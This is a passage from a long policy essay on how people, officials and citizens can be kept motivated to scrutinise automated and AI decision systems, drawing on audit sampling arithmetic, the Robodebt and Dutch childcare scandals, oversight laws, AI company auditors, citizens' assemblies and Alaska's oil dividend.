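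A third respondent described how the junior loop works in mathematics. Their first paper began when an older student needed someone to do simple but tedious calculations. AI could easily do those calculations now, but the project taught the respondent a lot and gave them a mentor for the rest of their doctorate. They urged mathematicians to keep giving students such projects even when ChatGPT could finish them.

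Losing human checkers would probably do less harm in mathematics than in most fields, because software can verify every step of a proof written in a suitable formal language. People still have to understand what the proof means and judge whether it answers the question they had in mind. No such software can confirm that a benefits decision was fair, so a similar loss of trained auditors would do more damage to oversight.

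### Pride, curiosity and duty

Many people check things carefully because they are proud of their work, curious, or convinced that it is their duty. The economic models leave out these motives. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative holds that professional norms alone can't sustain attention when an AI rarely fails, but this advice is based on theory, not an experiment.

The effect of pride may depend on what people are proud of. Suppose the checker in the simple example receives no bonus but gets satisfaction from catching an error. At an error rate of 0.1%, she would have to value each catch as much as a payment of 500 to make half effort, so this kind of pride would stop motivating her as errors became rare, just as pay does. But if she takes pride in checking properly, whether or not she finds anything, the error rate doesn't affect her effort. A careful pilot, for example, goes through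 the whole checklist before every flight, even though almost every item is usually fine.

Planted errors could help sustain the first kind of pride by giving people something to catch. The second kind probably depends more on training and on colleagues who notice careless work, both of which are harder to provide as a profession shrinks.

Curiosity is a less reliable motive for checking, because it draws people to what is new, and most checking is repetitive. It could still keep some people in fields like mathematics. *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) argues that mathematicians should care less about who proved a result and more about understanding it, explaining it and looking after a shared mathematical culture. A reporter for Understanding AI spoke to more than 20 mathematicians in Philadelphia and found many of them optimistic about AI's effect on their own work,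 at least in the near future (*Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*). They included prominent professors, who have less reason to fear for their careers than the students who answered the survey.

Under abundance, people with these motives would have plenty of time for checking. But they would choose what to check, and far more of them would choose a proof of a famous conjecture than the rules for calculating housing benefit.

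### Does reliable AI still need checking?

If an AI makes one error in a thousand cases, people may be right to check it less. Suppose it costs $20 to check a benefits claim thoroughly, and a wrong decision does $5,000 of harm. Checking every claim is worthwhile only if more than 0.4% of decisions are wrong. At an error rate of 0.1%, each $20 check prevents $5 of harm on average, so the office would do more good by spending the money elsewhere. Collins's reading of the recruiters' results and the model by Athey and colleagues both support leaving simple decisions to a sufficiently good AI.

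But somebody has to check whether the error rate really is 0.1%, and keep checking as the software and the claimants change. A random sample is enough. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, auditors would need to check about 30 claims at an error rate of 10%, 300 at 1% and 3,000 at 0.1%. These numbers hardly depend on how many claims the office handles. Checking 3,000 claims would cost $60,000, compared with $200 million for checking 10 million. The office could therefore manage with very few auditors, but they would need to be able to recognise errors and still be reading carefully at the 3,000th claim.

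An average error rate can also hide errors concentrated in one group. If the software was wrong only about people with two part-time jobs, who made up 1% of claimants, an overall error rate of 0.1% would mean that it got one in ten of their cases wrong. Auditors who knew this could focus on those claims, and the reward needed for half effort would fall from 500 to 5. For this reason, the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others over AI that is equally reliable at everything.

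Past reliability is least reassuring when someone wants the system to go wrong. If a minister had the software refuse claims from political opponents and left every other decision alone, the overall error rate would barely change. A random sample would contain few of those refusals, and to catch the problem, an auditor who came across one would have to doubt a system that had been right about nearly everything else.

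## What makes officials scrutinise the automated systems they run?

When an auditor reports a suspicious refusal, an official has to correct it. Officials who run automated systems usually have the authority to stop them, and many know enough to recognise when they should. In two well-documented failures of welfare administration, in Australia and the Netherlands, some officials recognised the problem years before their governments fixed it. But they or their superiors had stronger reasons to continue than to stop, until courts, journalists and members of parliament put pressure on them.

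### Why approving is safer than overruling

Suppose the software at a benefits office refuses a claim, and a caseworker suspects the refusal is wrong. Approving it takes her a minute, and if it turns out to be a mistake, she can say she followed a system her managers chose. If she overrules it, she has to write down her reasons and falls behind on other cases, and she alone is responsible for any mistake.

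Her managers may also notice wrong overrides more often than wrong approvals. Suppose a supervisor reviews overrides and catches half of the wrong ones, while only 5% of wrong approvals are ever discovered. If the caseworker is 60% sure that the software is wrong, approving the refusal gives her a 3% chance of getting into trouble (0.6 × 0.05), and overruling it gives her a 20% chance (0.4 × 0.5). She would have to be about 91% sure before overruling became the safer choice, even if it took no extra time. These figures are invented, but any office that checks overrides much more closely than approvals gives its staff a similar reason to approve.

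Officials sometimes risk more by following the software than by overriding it. Many American judges see a computer-generated risk score before they decide whether to release a defendant until trial. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites evidence from several places that judges often override recommendations to release people. Judges can expect press coverage if someone they release commits a violent crime, but probably not if they detain someone harmless. Fear of blame is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because judges also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

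Senior officials have more to lose by admitting a mistake. The head of a benefits office, for example, may have promised the minister savings, and her next promotion may depend on delivering them. If she suspends the software, she implies that thousands of past decisions were wrong and that the government may have to repay people. The bill grows every month she waits, which makes the problem harder to admit.

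Outsiders can make it riskier for officials to stay silent about a problem than to report it. A court can order repayment, a parliamentary committee can demand documents, and a newspaper can name those responsible. But they have to learn about the problem first, often from the officials who have most reason to hide it.

### Robodebt

From 2015 the Australian government used an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to reclaim welfare payments from people who had supposedly received too much. The scheme used simple arithmetic, which most people would not now call AI. The software took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. A woman who earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and correctly claimed benefits for the other half would seem to have earned $1,000 every fortnight. She would appear to have hidden income while on benefits, and would have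 to prove that she hadn't. The government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023).

Government lawyers identified Robodebt's legal problem before the scheme began, according to *Ten lessons for public servants from Robodebt* (Mulgan, 2024), which draws on the hearings and report of the royal commission into the scheme. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that the law required evidence of what a person had actually earned in each fortnight, so averaging alone could not prove a debt unless parliament changed the law. The minister preferred to avoid a change, which would have meant negotiating with the senate. Senior officials at the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, knew of the advice but concealed the legal problem. The proposal that went to cabinet misleadingly stated that the method of calculating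 overpayments would not change, and officials at Social Services let it through even though they knew this was wrong.

Staff who later raised problems failed to get them fixed. A pilot showed that an alarming number of people didn't reply to the letters, which undermined the assumption that silence meant they accepted the debt. Officials played this down because they sensed that their superiors did not want bad news. One deputy secretary reportedly screamed at a director who asked about recording the scheme's risks, and told her not to put them in writing. In February 2017 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, emailed the head of the department, Kathryn Campbell, to say that the agency was effectively "stealing" from its customers. The Northern Daily Leader reports that Campbell sent the complaint to the section responsible for the work rather than to the department's lawyers. Taylor retired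 in mid-2017.

Over the Christmas break of 2016–17, an acting secretary and an acting chief counsel, standing in for people on leave, had also asked whether the scheme was legal and suggested consulting the government's own solicitor. The regular secretary and chief counsel dropped the matter when they returned. The stand-ins had not spent two years defending the scheme, so they had less to lose by questioning it.

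External oversight failed for several years as well. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, opened an inquiry in January 2017. Social Services withheld its 2014 legal advice, and Human Services officials helped draft the Ombudsman's report. Ministers could then cite his office as support for the scheme's legality. According to The Canberra Times, a tribunal that hears benefit appeals was unconvinced that the debts were accurate in 431 cases going back to 2016. But each ruling settled only one person's debt, and the tribunal did not routinely publish rulings at this level, so the department could lose a case and continue the scheme.

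Mulgan attributes the departments' decision to seek independent legal advice to two Federal Court cases, not to the warnings from staff. In 2019 Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, took up the case of Madeleine Masterton, but the government cut her debt to zero before a judge could rule on it. Legal Aid then brought a second case for Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had taken. The departments sought the advice almost four years after the scheme began, and in November 2019 the government conceded that Amato's debt was unlawful.

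Officials who had kept quiet were punished lightly. The Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken their code of conduct 97 times. Only the four who still worked for the public service received penalties, which ranged from reprimands and fines to demotions. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading the other department in 2015 and one by misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It did not refer either official to prosecutors, because key admissions could not be used in a criminal court.

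The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended allowing disciplinary findings against officials who had already left. It also proposed a body to audit automated decisions, and a legal duty on departments to help the Ombudsman. These changes would make it riskier for officials to stay silent about a problem, but somebody would still have to uncover it.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

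The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters over more than a decade. When parents lacked proof of payment for even a small part of their childcare costs, it often demanded the whole year's benefit back. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros and lost their homes.

Software played a smaller part than in Australia, because officials chose this all-or-nothing rule. But from 2013 a self-learning model also gave applications a risk score, and staff checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. The model treated a lack of Dutch nationality as a risk factor. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the staff were not told why the model had picked an application. They could examine the parent's papers but had no way to judge whether the risk score was justified.

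Parents in Eindhoven and their lawyer, Eva González Pérez, began challenging the authority in 2014. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the benefits service, wrote a memo concluding that it had treated a group of these parents wrongly and should compensate them. The national ombudsman also called for compensation that August. Managers did not follow Palmen's advice, and the public did not learn of her memo until 2020.

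*Unprecedented Injustice*, the parliamentary committee's December 2020 report on the scandal, described strong political pressure to be tough on fraud. That pressure had grown in 2013 after news that gangs were using Bulgarian migrants to claim Dutch benefits. Officials risked another fraud scandal if they relaxed the rules. They could also defend the all-or-nothing rule by pointing out that the Council of State, the highest court for these cases, had upheld it for years.

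Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept demanding documents, and reporters at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws published what they found. In October 2019 the Council of State abandoned its strict reading of the law. A junior finance minister resigned that December, and the whole government followed in January 2021.

Both countries relied heavily on outsiders to correct the failures, but outsiders had also helped cause the Dutch one. The committee blamed parliament for passing harsh laws and the courts for failing to protect parents. Pressure from legislators makes officials more careful about whichever mistakes legislators care about, and for years most legislators cared more about fraud than about wrongful accusations.

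The insiders' warnings later helped investigators establish what managers had known. But these two cases can't show how often officials keep quiet, because governments don't hold royal commissions into faulty systems that officials fix promptly.

### Rules that require human oversight

Many governments respond to the risks of automated decisions by requiring a person to be involved. Green examined 41 such laws, proposals and guidance documents. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by software, a limit an agency can get around by having someone click to approve each one. Others let staff depart from the software's advice, or demand "meaningful" oversight without defining the term.

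Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. Most of the research he reviews finds that people are bad at telling when an algorithm is wrong. Police in London, for instance, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Explanations of how a system reached its answer can lead people to trust wrong answers more. If human oversight doesn't work, requiring it makes a poor system look safe. It also shifts the blame from the leaders who chose the system to the caseworker who approved its output.

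Green's example from the courts is a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that allowed judges to use a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, provided that they also saw a list of its known problems and used their own discretion. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that a score has no purpose if judges may use it only to reach decisions they would have made anyway.

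The evidence that people oversee algorithms badly is stronger than the evidence that oversight rules cause governments to adopt bad algorithms. To show that the rules have this effect, researchers would need to know what agencies would have done without them. People also do not always fail at oversight. Green cites a study of child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

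Green proposes that agencies justify a system before they use it. They would have to publish their reasons, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and the public would have to review and approve them. Senior officials would then have to answer the hard questions before they have a record to defend. In Australia, this requirement might have exposed the 2014 legal advice, if the department had been honest. But public approval is a weak check if hardly anyone takes part, which is likely because of rational ignorance.

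The European Union regulates the design of AI systems as well as the people using them. *Article 14* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires companies to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, in order to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The systems must also let overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

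Article 14 is already law but does not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the rules take effect on 2 December 2027 for listed sensitive uses, including deciding who qualifies for public benefits. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, they take effect on 2 August 2028. The EU postponed them this year, partly because the bodies writing the technical standards missed two deadlines.

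When Article 14 applies, it should increase overseers' capacity to understand the system. Another part of the Act requires the organisation using the system to give overseers training and authority. Neither provision gives them much motive to scrutinise the system. A caseworker with a clear explanation on her screen and a button to stop the software would still be safer approving its refusal if her managers questioned every override.

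### When the industry is rich

Officials may also avoid confronting a wealthy industry because it could offer them their next job. Ariel Paz-Sawicki and Lior Herman studied this in Israel, which discovered large offshore gas fields in 2009 and 2010. Paz-Sawicki describes their work in *Can Fossil-Fuel Wealth Weaken Even Strong Democracies?* (2026). They interviewed 22 senior officials, regulators and industry figures, and used public records to identify 32 former officials who had moved into the gas industry. The 32 included three former competition commissioners, three former commissioners for oil and gas, and a former minister of finance and of energy.

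The industry lost some disputes. In 2011 Israel doubled the public's share of gas profits despite heavy lobbying, and it later limited exports. But when the competition commissioner, David Gilo, tried to break up the gas monopoly in 2015, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu intervened, and the government adopted a plan that left the monopoly with 90% of the gas. Several regulators who opposed the plan lost their posts. Gas owners also had stakes in or business ties with the country's two leading television channels, and the industry used its advertising to reward friendly coverage and punish critics.

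Paz-Sawicki and Herman hypothesise that gas wealth may have worsened a decline in Israeli democracy that had other causes, including the occupation of the Palestinians and rising ultra-nationalism. The 32 moves are also hard to interpret without knowing how many officials left for other industries. A company may hire a former regulator for her expertise, and the hope of a job may have had no influence on her earlier decisions.

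The dismissals are more direct evidence of pressure, because they show other officials that opposition could lose them their jobs. Norway's example suggests that strong institutions can withstand sudden wealth, but Israel also had independent regulators, and the prime minister could override them. If AI companies came to supply much of a government's revenue, its leaders would have a similar reason to overrule a regulator who threatened the companies' profits.

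### Auditors chosen by the companies they audit

Private companies own many of the most powerful AI systems, so governments are also relying on these companies to arrange some of their own oversight. On 3 December 2026, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December. According to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company also "will aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance by 31 January 2027.

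These commitments give companies some reason to look for problems, since an auditor's criticism could embarrass them before investors and the government. But they are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Neither news report mentions any rule about who pays the auditors, who can dismiss them or whether they must publish their findings. Unless the companies agree otherwise, each will presumably pay its own auditor and be free to replace it.

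An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked affects how truthfully they report. Factories there had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan instead assigned auditors to randomly chosen factories, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

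The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much the source of payment alone mattered. Remeasuring smoke is also much easier than checking someone's judgment that an AI model is safe. Still, the central fund would be simple to copy. The six companies could pay into a similar fund, and a public body could assign the auditors and decide whether to keep them.

An independent board committee would be a weaker substitute. American law has such committees hire a listed company's financial auditors, and this works reasonably well because the directors represent the shareholders, whom false accounts would harm. But an unsafe model could mainly harm people who own no shares.

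### If officials did not need their salaries

Under abundance, public jobs might be few and well paid, and the people who held them could live comfortably without them. An official with a secure income could refuse an unlawful order, or resign and speak to a journalist, without worrying about her mortgage. But she would also have less reason to fear dismissal or a fine if she neglected her work. In Australia, the public service could not penalise people who had left it, and under abundance any official could afford to leave.

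Money does not seem to have been the main motive in Robodebt. The Australian Public Service Commission describes the officials it investigated as highly experienced, with "impeccable professional reputations", and thinks that many became fixated on delivering the savings that ministers wanted. People who care about being useful to a minister, or about rising to the top of a department, would still care if they received a dividend. They might care more, because a senior public post would be one of the few jobs left that brought authority and respect. Officials would then have reasons other than pay to fear losing their positions.

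Job offers from industry might tempt officials less if they already had plenty of money. But an AI company could still offer interesting work and influence, which might be scarcer than money.

AI could also free an official from routine cases and give her time to investigate doubtful ones. But if a government saved money by cutting staff as fast as the software improved, each official would be responsible for far more decisions. She could no longer correct many of them individually, and would have to either trust the whole system or stop it.

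Legislators and the press would put less pressure on officials if voters and readers lost interest. Pressure from courts is more likely to last, because one person with a grievance can start a case even if nobody else cares. Someone who lived entirely on a state payment would have a strong reason to sue if the government wrongly reduced it. She would still need a lawyer, a judge the government could not remove, and a ruling that applied to other people as well. Australia's government avoided such a ruling in Masterton's case by cancelling her debt.

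A small public service would also be easier for a government to control. A minister can't personally choose thousands of caseworkers, but could choose twenty who were unlikely to object. Independent appointments and protection from dismissal would therefore matter more than they do now, even if none of the twenty needed the salary.

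## Could pay, duty or a personal stake keep citizens involved?

The outsiders who made the Australian and Dutch governments correct their systems were mostly victims, lawyers, reporters and legislators, who already had reasons to persist. Other citizens would need another reason to take part. A government could pay them, require them to participate, choose them by lot, or give them a share of public wealth to protect. All of these can increase participation, but whether participants scrutinise anything depends mainly on what they have to do.

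### Paying people to attend

Athens at first refused to pay citizens for attending its assembly. When too few came, officials tried other ways to attract them. Then, around 400 BC, a politician named Agyrrhius introduced a payment of one obol a day. Heracleides of Clazomenae raised it to two obols, and Agyrrhius raised it again to three, the same as a juror's daily pay. By the 320s the city paid six obols for an ordinary meeting and nine for the main meeting, which it held ten times a year.

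The pay seems to have drawn people to the assembly. In *Assemblywomen*, a comedy Aristophanes wrote in the 390s BC, one man arrives too late to collect his three obols. But the pay didn't necessarily make people attentive. At the main meeting, citizens voted on whether officials were doing their jobs well, and each man, as one voter among thousands, had about as little reason as a modern voter to study the question beforehand.

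Athens used smaller groups to examine its officials more closely. Every official had to submit accounts at the end of his year. Auditors chosen by lot checked them, and a jury of several hundred could convict him. Jury pay stayed at three obols despite inflation, yet enough men still volunteered. Many may have been farmers and craftsmen whose grown children could do the work at home. In an economy of abundance, nobody would lose a day's wages by serving, so a small fee might be enough.

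Atkinson (1996), in *The Case for a Participation Income*, proposed a regular citizen's income on the condition that people take part in society. According to BIEN's *Political Quarterly special issue on Tony Atkinson's Participation Income*, people could meet the condition by working, caring for someone, volunteering or studying, and those unable to work would also qualify. The condition was meant to answer the complaint that a basic income gives people money for nothing.

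A government could add oversight to the list of qualifying activities, such as time spent on a panel that reviews the benefits software. But people could still qualify by coaching football, and a government that decided which activities counted could leave out groups that criticised it. The condition might also make little difference. The Citizen's Income Trust, which favours an unconditional payment, cites Malcolm Torry's estimate that Atkinson's test would exclude only 1.2% of the British population, at considerable administrative cost. A stricter test would require officials to check how everyone spent their time, and the Finnish experiment suggests that people may trust the state more without such checks.

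Some payments reward people for what they find. Under the American False Claims Act, someone who sues on the government's behalf over fraud against it can keep 15 to 30% of what the government recovers. But most people who know enough to sue are insiders, and the law doesn't cover cases where the government cheats its citizens. A benefits office could pay anyone who found a wrongful refusal. It could also plant errors, known as sentinel tasks, to reward people who looked carefully when there was nothing else to find.

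### When money weakens duty

Offering money can also make people less willing to do something for the public good. In the 1990s Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked Swiss residents whether they would accept a nuclear waste site in their community. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013) reports that 50.8% of 305 residents were willing when money was not mentioned, but only 24.6% when the question included compensation. In a second survey, of 206 residents, willingness fell from 41.0% to 27.4%. The size of the offer made no difference.

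Frey and Oberholzer-Gee argue that money crowded out civic duty. Someone who felt obliged to accept her share of a national burden may have stopped feeling obliged once the government offered to pay for her consent. Later studies disagree about how general the effect is. Simora, Frondel and Vance, in *Does Financial Compensation Increase the Acceptance of Power Lines?*, found that offering Germans personal compensation made them less willing to accept new lines, while offering it to their community had no effect. But in an experiment on nuclear power and waste, Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues found that financial incentives weakened people's inclination to enjoy the benefits while leaving the costs to others.

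All these studies asked people to put up with something unwelcome near their homes. A fee for attending a meeting is less likely to feel like a bribe, because it covers the person's time and doesn't depend on what she decides. It could still feel like one if the office under review paid her and could choose whether to invite her back.

### Making people vote

Australia made voting in federal elections compulsory in 1924. Turnout rose from below 60% in 1922 to above 91% in 1925 and has remained around 90% or higher, although the fine for not voting is only A$20. About one voter in twenty now casts an invalid ballot.

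Compulsory voting can give people leverage even if they learn nothing about politics. Australian states introduced it at different times, which allowed Anthony Fowler to estimate its effects in *Electoral and Policy Consequences of Voter Turnout* (2013). Turnout rose by 24 percentage points and the Labor Party's vote share by 7 to 10 points. Politicians could no longer ignore working-class people who had previously stayed at home. If people lost their economic leverage under abundance, compulsory voting could at least stop politicians from ignoring people who would otherwise not vote.

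Compulsory voting probably does much less to inform voters than to raise turnout. Brazilians may vote at 16 and must vote from 18. In *A Test for the Rational Ignorance Hypothesis* (2014), Fernanda Leite Lopez de Leon and Renata Rizzi compared students on either side of 18. Those who had to vote were more likely to vote, but voting did not make them know more about politics or follow the news more. Peter Loewen, Henry Milner and Bruce Hicks found much the same among students in Quebec, some of whom had to vote to receive a payment.

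However, Victoria Shineman found that people she encouraged to vote in San Francisco's 2011 city election, partly with money, became better informed. The results may differ because people have more to learn in a city election than in a national one, or because a reward affects them differently from a fine. Still, Downs's theory would predict the Brazilian result, since compulsion doesn't make any single vote more likely to decide an election.

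### What jurors do differently

Jurors also have to attend, but their job takes more than a few minutes. They hear both sides, see the evidence and have to discuss it with people who may disagree. Where a verdict must be unanimous, any one of twelve jurors can block it, so each has a strong reason to pay attention.

Jury service also seems to make some people more likely to vote. For *The Jury and Democracy* (2010), John Gastil and colleagues matched American court records with voting records. Among people who had seldom voted before, later turnout was several percentage points higher for those who deliberated in a criminal trial than for those whose service ended before deliberation. Jurors don't control whether a trial ends early, for example because the defendant pleads guilty, so the two groups were probably similar to begin with. Civil trials generally had no such effect, perhaps because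 less was at stake.

This is good evidence that compulsory participation does not have to be shallow, although people who vote more often do not necessarily watch the government more closely. California's civil grand juries come closer to oversight. In each county, a group of residents, usually 19, spends a year investigating local government. They can inspect records and question officials, and the agencies they criticise must reply in writing, though they can reject the recommendations. The work takes so much time and pays so little that many members are retired. Abundance would allow many more people to serve.

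### Choosing citizens by lot

A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lottery to study a public question and make recommendations. Organisers usually invite a random sample of residents, then draw members from those who accept, balancing the group by characteristics such as age, sex and education.

The German-speaking region of Belgium, often called East Belgium, has made citizen deliberation a permanent part of its government. The region has about 77,000 inhabitants and its own parliament, which voted unanimously in 2019 to create a Citizens' Council of 24 people. The council chooses topics and convenes a temporary assembly of 25 to 50 residents for each one. Niessen and Reuchamps (2022), who helped design the rules, explain them in *Institutionalising Citizen Deliberation in Parliament*. Council members serve for 18 months and are chosen by lottery from people who have already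 sat in an assembly.

An assembly tries to reach consensus and otherwise needs a four-fifths majority. Its recommendations are not binding, but members of parliament and the responsible minister must discuss them with the assembly in public, justify any they reject, and later report on their progress with those they accept.

The table compares the public draw for East Belgium's first council with two recent assemblies on AI.

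| | East Belgium's first council, 2019 | French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | Snohomish County, United States, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invitations | 1,000 | 7,000 | About 15,000 |
| People willing to serve | 115 (11.5%) | 177 (2.5%) | Not reported |
| Members chosen from them | 12, plus 12 substitutes | 40 | 29 |
| Payment | €64 for a meeting under four hours, double for a longer one | Not reported | $500 for three weekends |
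| What politicians had to do | Discuss recommendations and justify rejections | Nothing | Respond |

East Belgium's acceptance rate was unusually high. Niessen and Reuchamps put the average elsewhere at about 5%. Six years later, the parliament drew about 2,000 names to fill some 30 seats, according to a press release from the scheme, known locally as Bürgerdialog (2025). The assembly would meet on about five Saturdays, and the organisers offered help with childcare and language.

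More free time would remove only some of the reasons people decline to join citizens' assemblies. When Vincent Jacquet interviewed Belgians who had turned down invitations, some said they were busy, but others disliked public meetings, doubted their own ability or expected the assembly to have no influence.

### What East Belgium's assemblies have achieved

*Citizens' Dialogue in East Belgium with impact*, an article by supporters of citizens' assemblies, reports that parliament adopted 41 recommendations from the first four assemblies in full or in part. Seven of the 14 recommendations on care had an effect, including one that led to staffing standards for care facilities. Carnegie UK's *The Ostbelgien Model* (2026) gives another example, a ban on smartphones in schools that took effect in 2025 after one assembly proposed a partial ban and a later group proposed a total one.

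The count probably overstates the assemblies' influence. In *The Ostbelgien Model*, Velghe, Bottin and colleagues (2025) report that some early recommendations described things the region already did to some extent, and others were too vague to turn into law. A deputy, José Grommes, made a similar point to the local broadcaster BRF about recommendations on migration.

The assemblies mostly advise on policy. The council comes closer to oversight when it checks what politicians have done with that advice. The 2019 law required only that someone keep the council informed, but its members now regularly meet ministers and sit in on committee meetings. Velghe and colleagues think this follow-up and the power to choose topics do the most to make citizens feel that the process is theirs.

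Parliament has since taken back some of that power. At least one topic must now come from its leadership, because members wanted advice on their priorities. The council still chooses the others, so parliament can't keep an embarrassing subject off the agenda. But parliament could change the rules again by passing another law.

The scheme has also reached few people. BRF reported that after five years most residents still seemed to know little about it, and that about three dozen people came to an information event. With one 30-person assembly a year, about 1,800 people would serve over 60 years, or roughly one resident in forty.

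Abundance could allow a much larger scheme. If a country had 50 million adults and each served once every ten years, in groups of 30, it would hold about 167,000 assemblies a year. They could examine every benefits office, hospital and police force in the country. But almost everyone would have to accept the invitation to serve, and today about nineteen in twenty people refuse, so service might have to be compulsory, as it is for juries.

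### Assemblies on AI

The Swiss assembly met for four days in November 2025 at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the assembly's 20 proposals included an independent body to audit AI and a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. The organisers intended the proposals only to inform politicians and the public.

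The lottery did not make the members typical of the population. Of the people willing to serve, 49% had a university-level education, compared with 44% of everyone who answered the organisers' survey. The organisers reduced this to 37.5% when they chose the members. But the members also voted regularly in referendums, so the assembly mostly gave more to do to people who were already involved. They viewed AI more favourably by the end, which could reflect what they had learned or the influence of their hosts, since the AI Center's own professor gave some of the main talks. (The members themselves rated the organisers as highly neutral.)

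The American assembly dealt with particular systems. Snohomish County, in Washington State, convened it after reporters found that local officials were using ChatGPT to answer residents' emails and draft policy. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports that members saw a list of the AI tools the county already used. Some were surprised that one helped emergency operators decide what to ask callers.

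Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* quotes Al Hleileh, a company founder who spoke to the assembly's members, as saying they wanted to know whether a system could be wrong in specific cases and not just on average. They also asked who was accountable when an algorithm influenced a decision about someone's benefits. These are good questions for an auditor too, and some of the members asking them had not known what a large language model was a few weeks earlier.

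Members had more reason to learn than voters do, because each of them could change the outcome. The group had 29 members, and proposals needed 80% support. The proposal that AI should be a tool for employees and not replace whole departments got 79%, one vote short.

But the assembly's members could not question the county employees who worked with the systems. The county executive kept staff away to protect the assembly's independence, which also shielded the staff from scrutiny by the assembly. The assembly passed 35 recommendations, including one for a permanent oversight board that would classify systems by risk and plan audits. Council members promised only to consider turning the recommendations into law.

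Other proposals are more ambitious. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a report that urges the British government to set up a standing assembly on AI. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, propose a global one. They argue that rival companies and countries would be willing to slow down if each could see the others doing so, but that evaluators brought in by the companies can't give rivals that assurance. Rivals might find an assembly independent of companies and governments more believable. It would still need inspectors, because people chosen by lot can't tell on their own whether a company is secretly training a more powerful model.

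### Alaska's dividend and its defenders

Jay Hammond, Alaska's governor from 1974 to 1982, thought people would guard public money if they received some of it. The state had begun saving part of its oil revenue in the Permanent Fund, and he feared that legislators would eventually spend it. *Who Owns the Permanent Fund Dividend, You or the State?*, an opinion article in Must Read Alaska, explains that he expected a yearly dividend to show Alaskans that they owned the fund, and that they would rebel if the legislature tried to raid it. He hoped to surround the fund with what he called a "militant ring" of citizens.

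Alaskans did defend the fund. In 1999 the state asked them whether it could use some of the fund's earnings to help balance the budget, after paying dividends and protecting the fund against inflation. About 83% said no. The Canadian province of Alberta also created an oil fund in 1976, but pays no regular dividend from it. Alberta stopped adding oil revenue to its fund in 1987, and by 2024 the fund held about C$23 billion, less than a third of Alaska's. This comparison supports Hammond's argument, but Alaska's constitution also protects its fund by requiring the state to save some oil revenue and forbidding it to spend the principal. Norway has protected a far larger fund without paying a dividend.

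The dividend itself proved easier to cut. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for it, and the legislature did not override him. One serving and two former legislators sued in *Wielechowski v. State*, but the Alaska Supreme Court upheld the veto the following year. Voters reacted in 2018. Walker dropped his re-election campaign while trailing, and Mike Dunleavy won after promising full dividends and repayment of the withheld money. Crime was also a major issue, so the election was not only about the dividend.

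These voters may have been defending the payment more than watching the budget. Dividends now compete directly with other state spending, because withdrawals from the fund supply over half of the state's unrestricted revenue, according to Must Read Alaska's *The Great Debate*. State representative Carolyn Hall told a panel organised by the policy forum Commonwealth North that Alaska would not have a durable financial plan until it decided what to do about the dividend. Hammond had partly intended this competition, and argued in a newspaper column that the state should cut other programmes before it trimmed dividends.

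Some Alaskans did examine the rest of the budget when it affected them. Dunleavy's large spending cuts in 2019, including cuts to the state university, led opponents to start a campaign to remove him from office. A dividend is still easier to watch than a budget because everyone knows how much they received last year, but even the payment has become harder to follow. McCabe, a legislator who wants the dividend to have stronger legal protection, complains in *my writing on the alaska permanent fund dividend* that legislators have buried it in the operating budget, where voters can hardly see who supported it.

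### Public funds that own AI

Several proposals would give the public a similar stake in AI. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that large companies should each year give shares worth 2.5% of their value to a national fund, which would distribute money and shares to every adult. OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes a public wealth fund that could pay its returns directly to citizens. In 2025, Anthropic included national funds with stakes in AI in a list of possible policies.

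Such a fund might give people a sense of ownership, but it could also make them less willing to restrain the companies they owned. Suppose a woman receives $10,000 a year from the fund, and a new safety rule would cut the companies' profits and her dividend by 5%. She would notice the missing $500 but not the accident that the rule prevented. Alaska's dividend creates less of this conflict because its fund holds investments from around the world and no longer depends only on oil. An AI fund could also reduce the conflict by investing in the whole economy.

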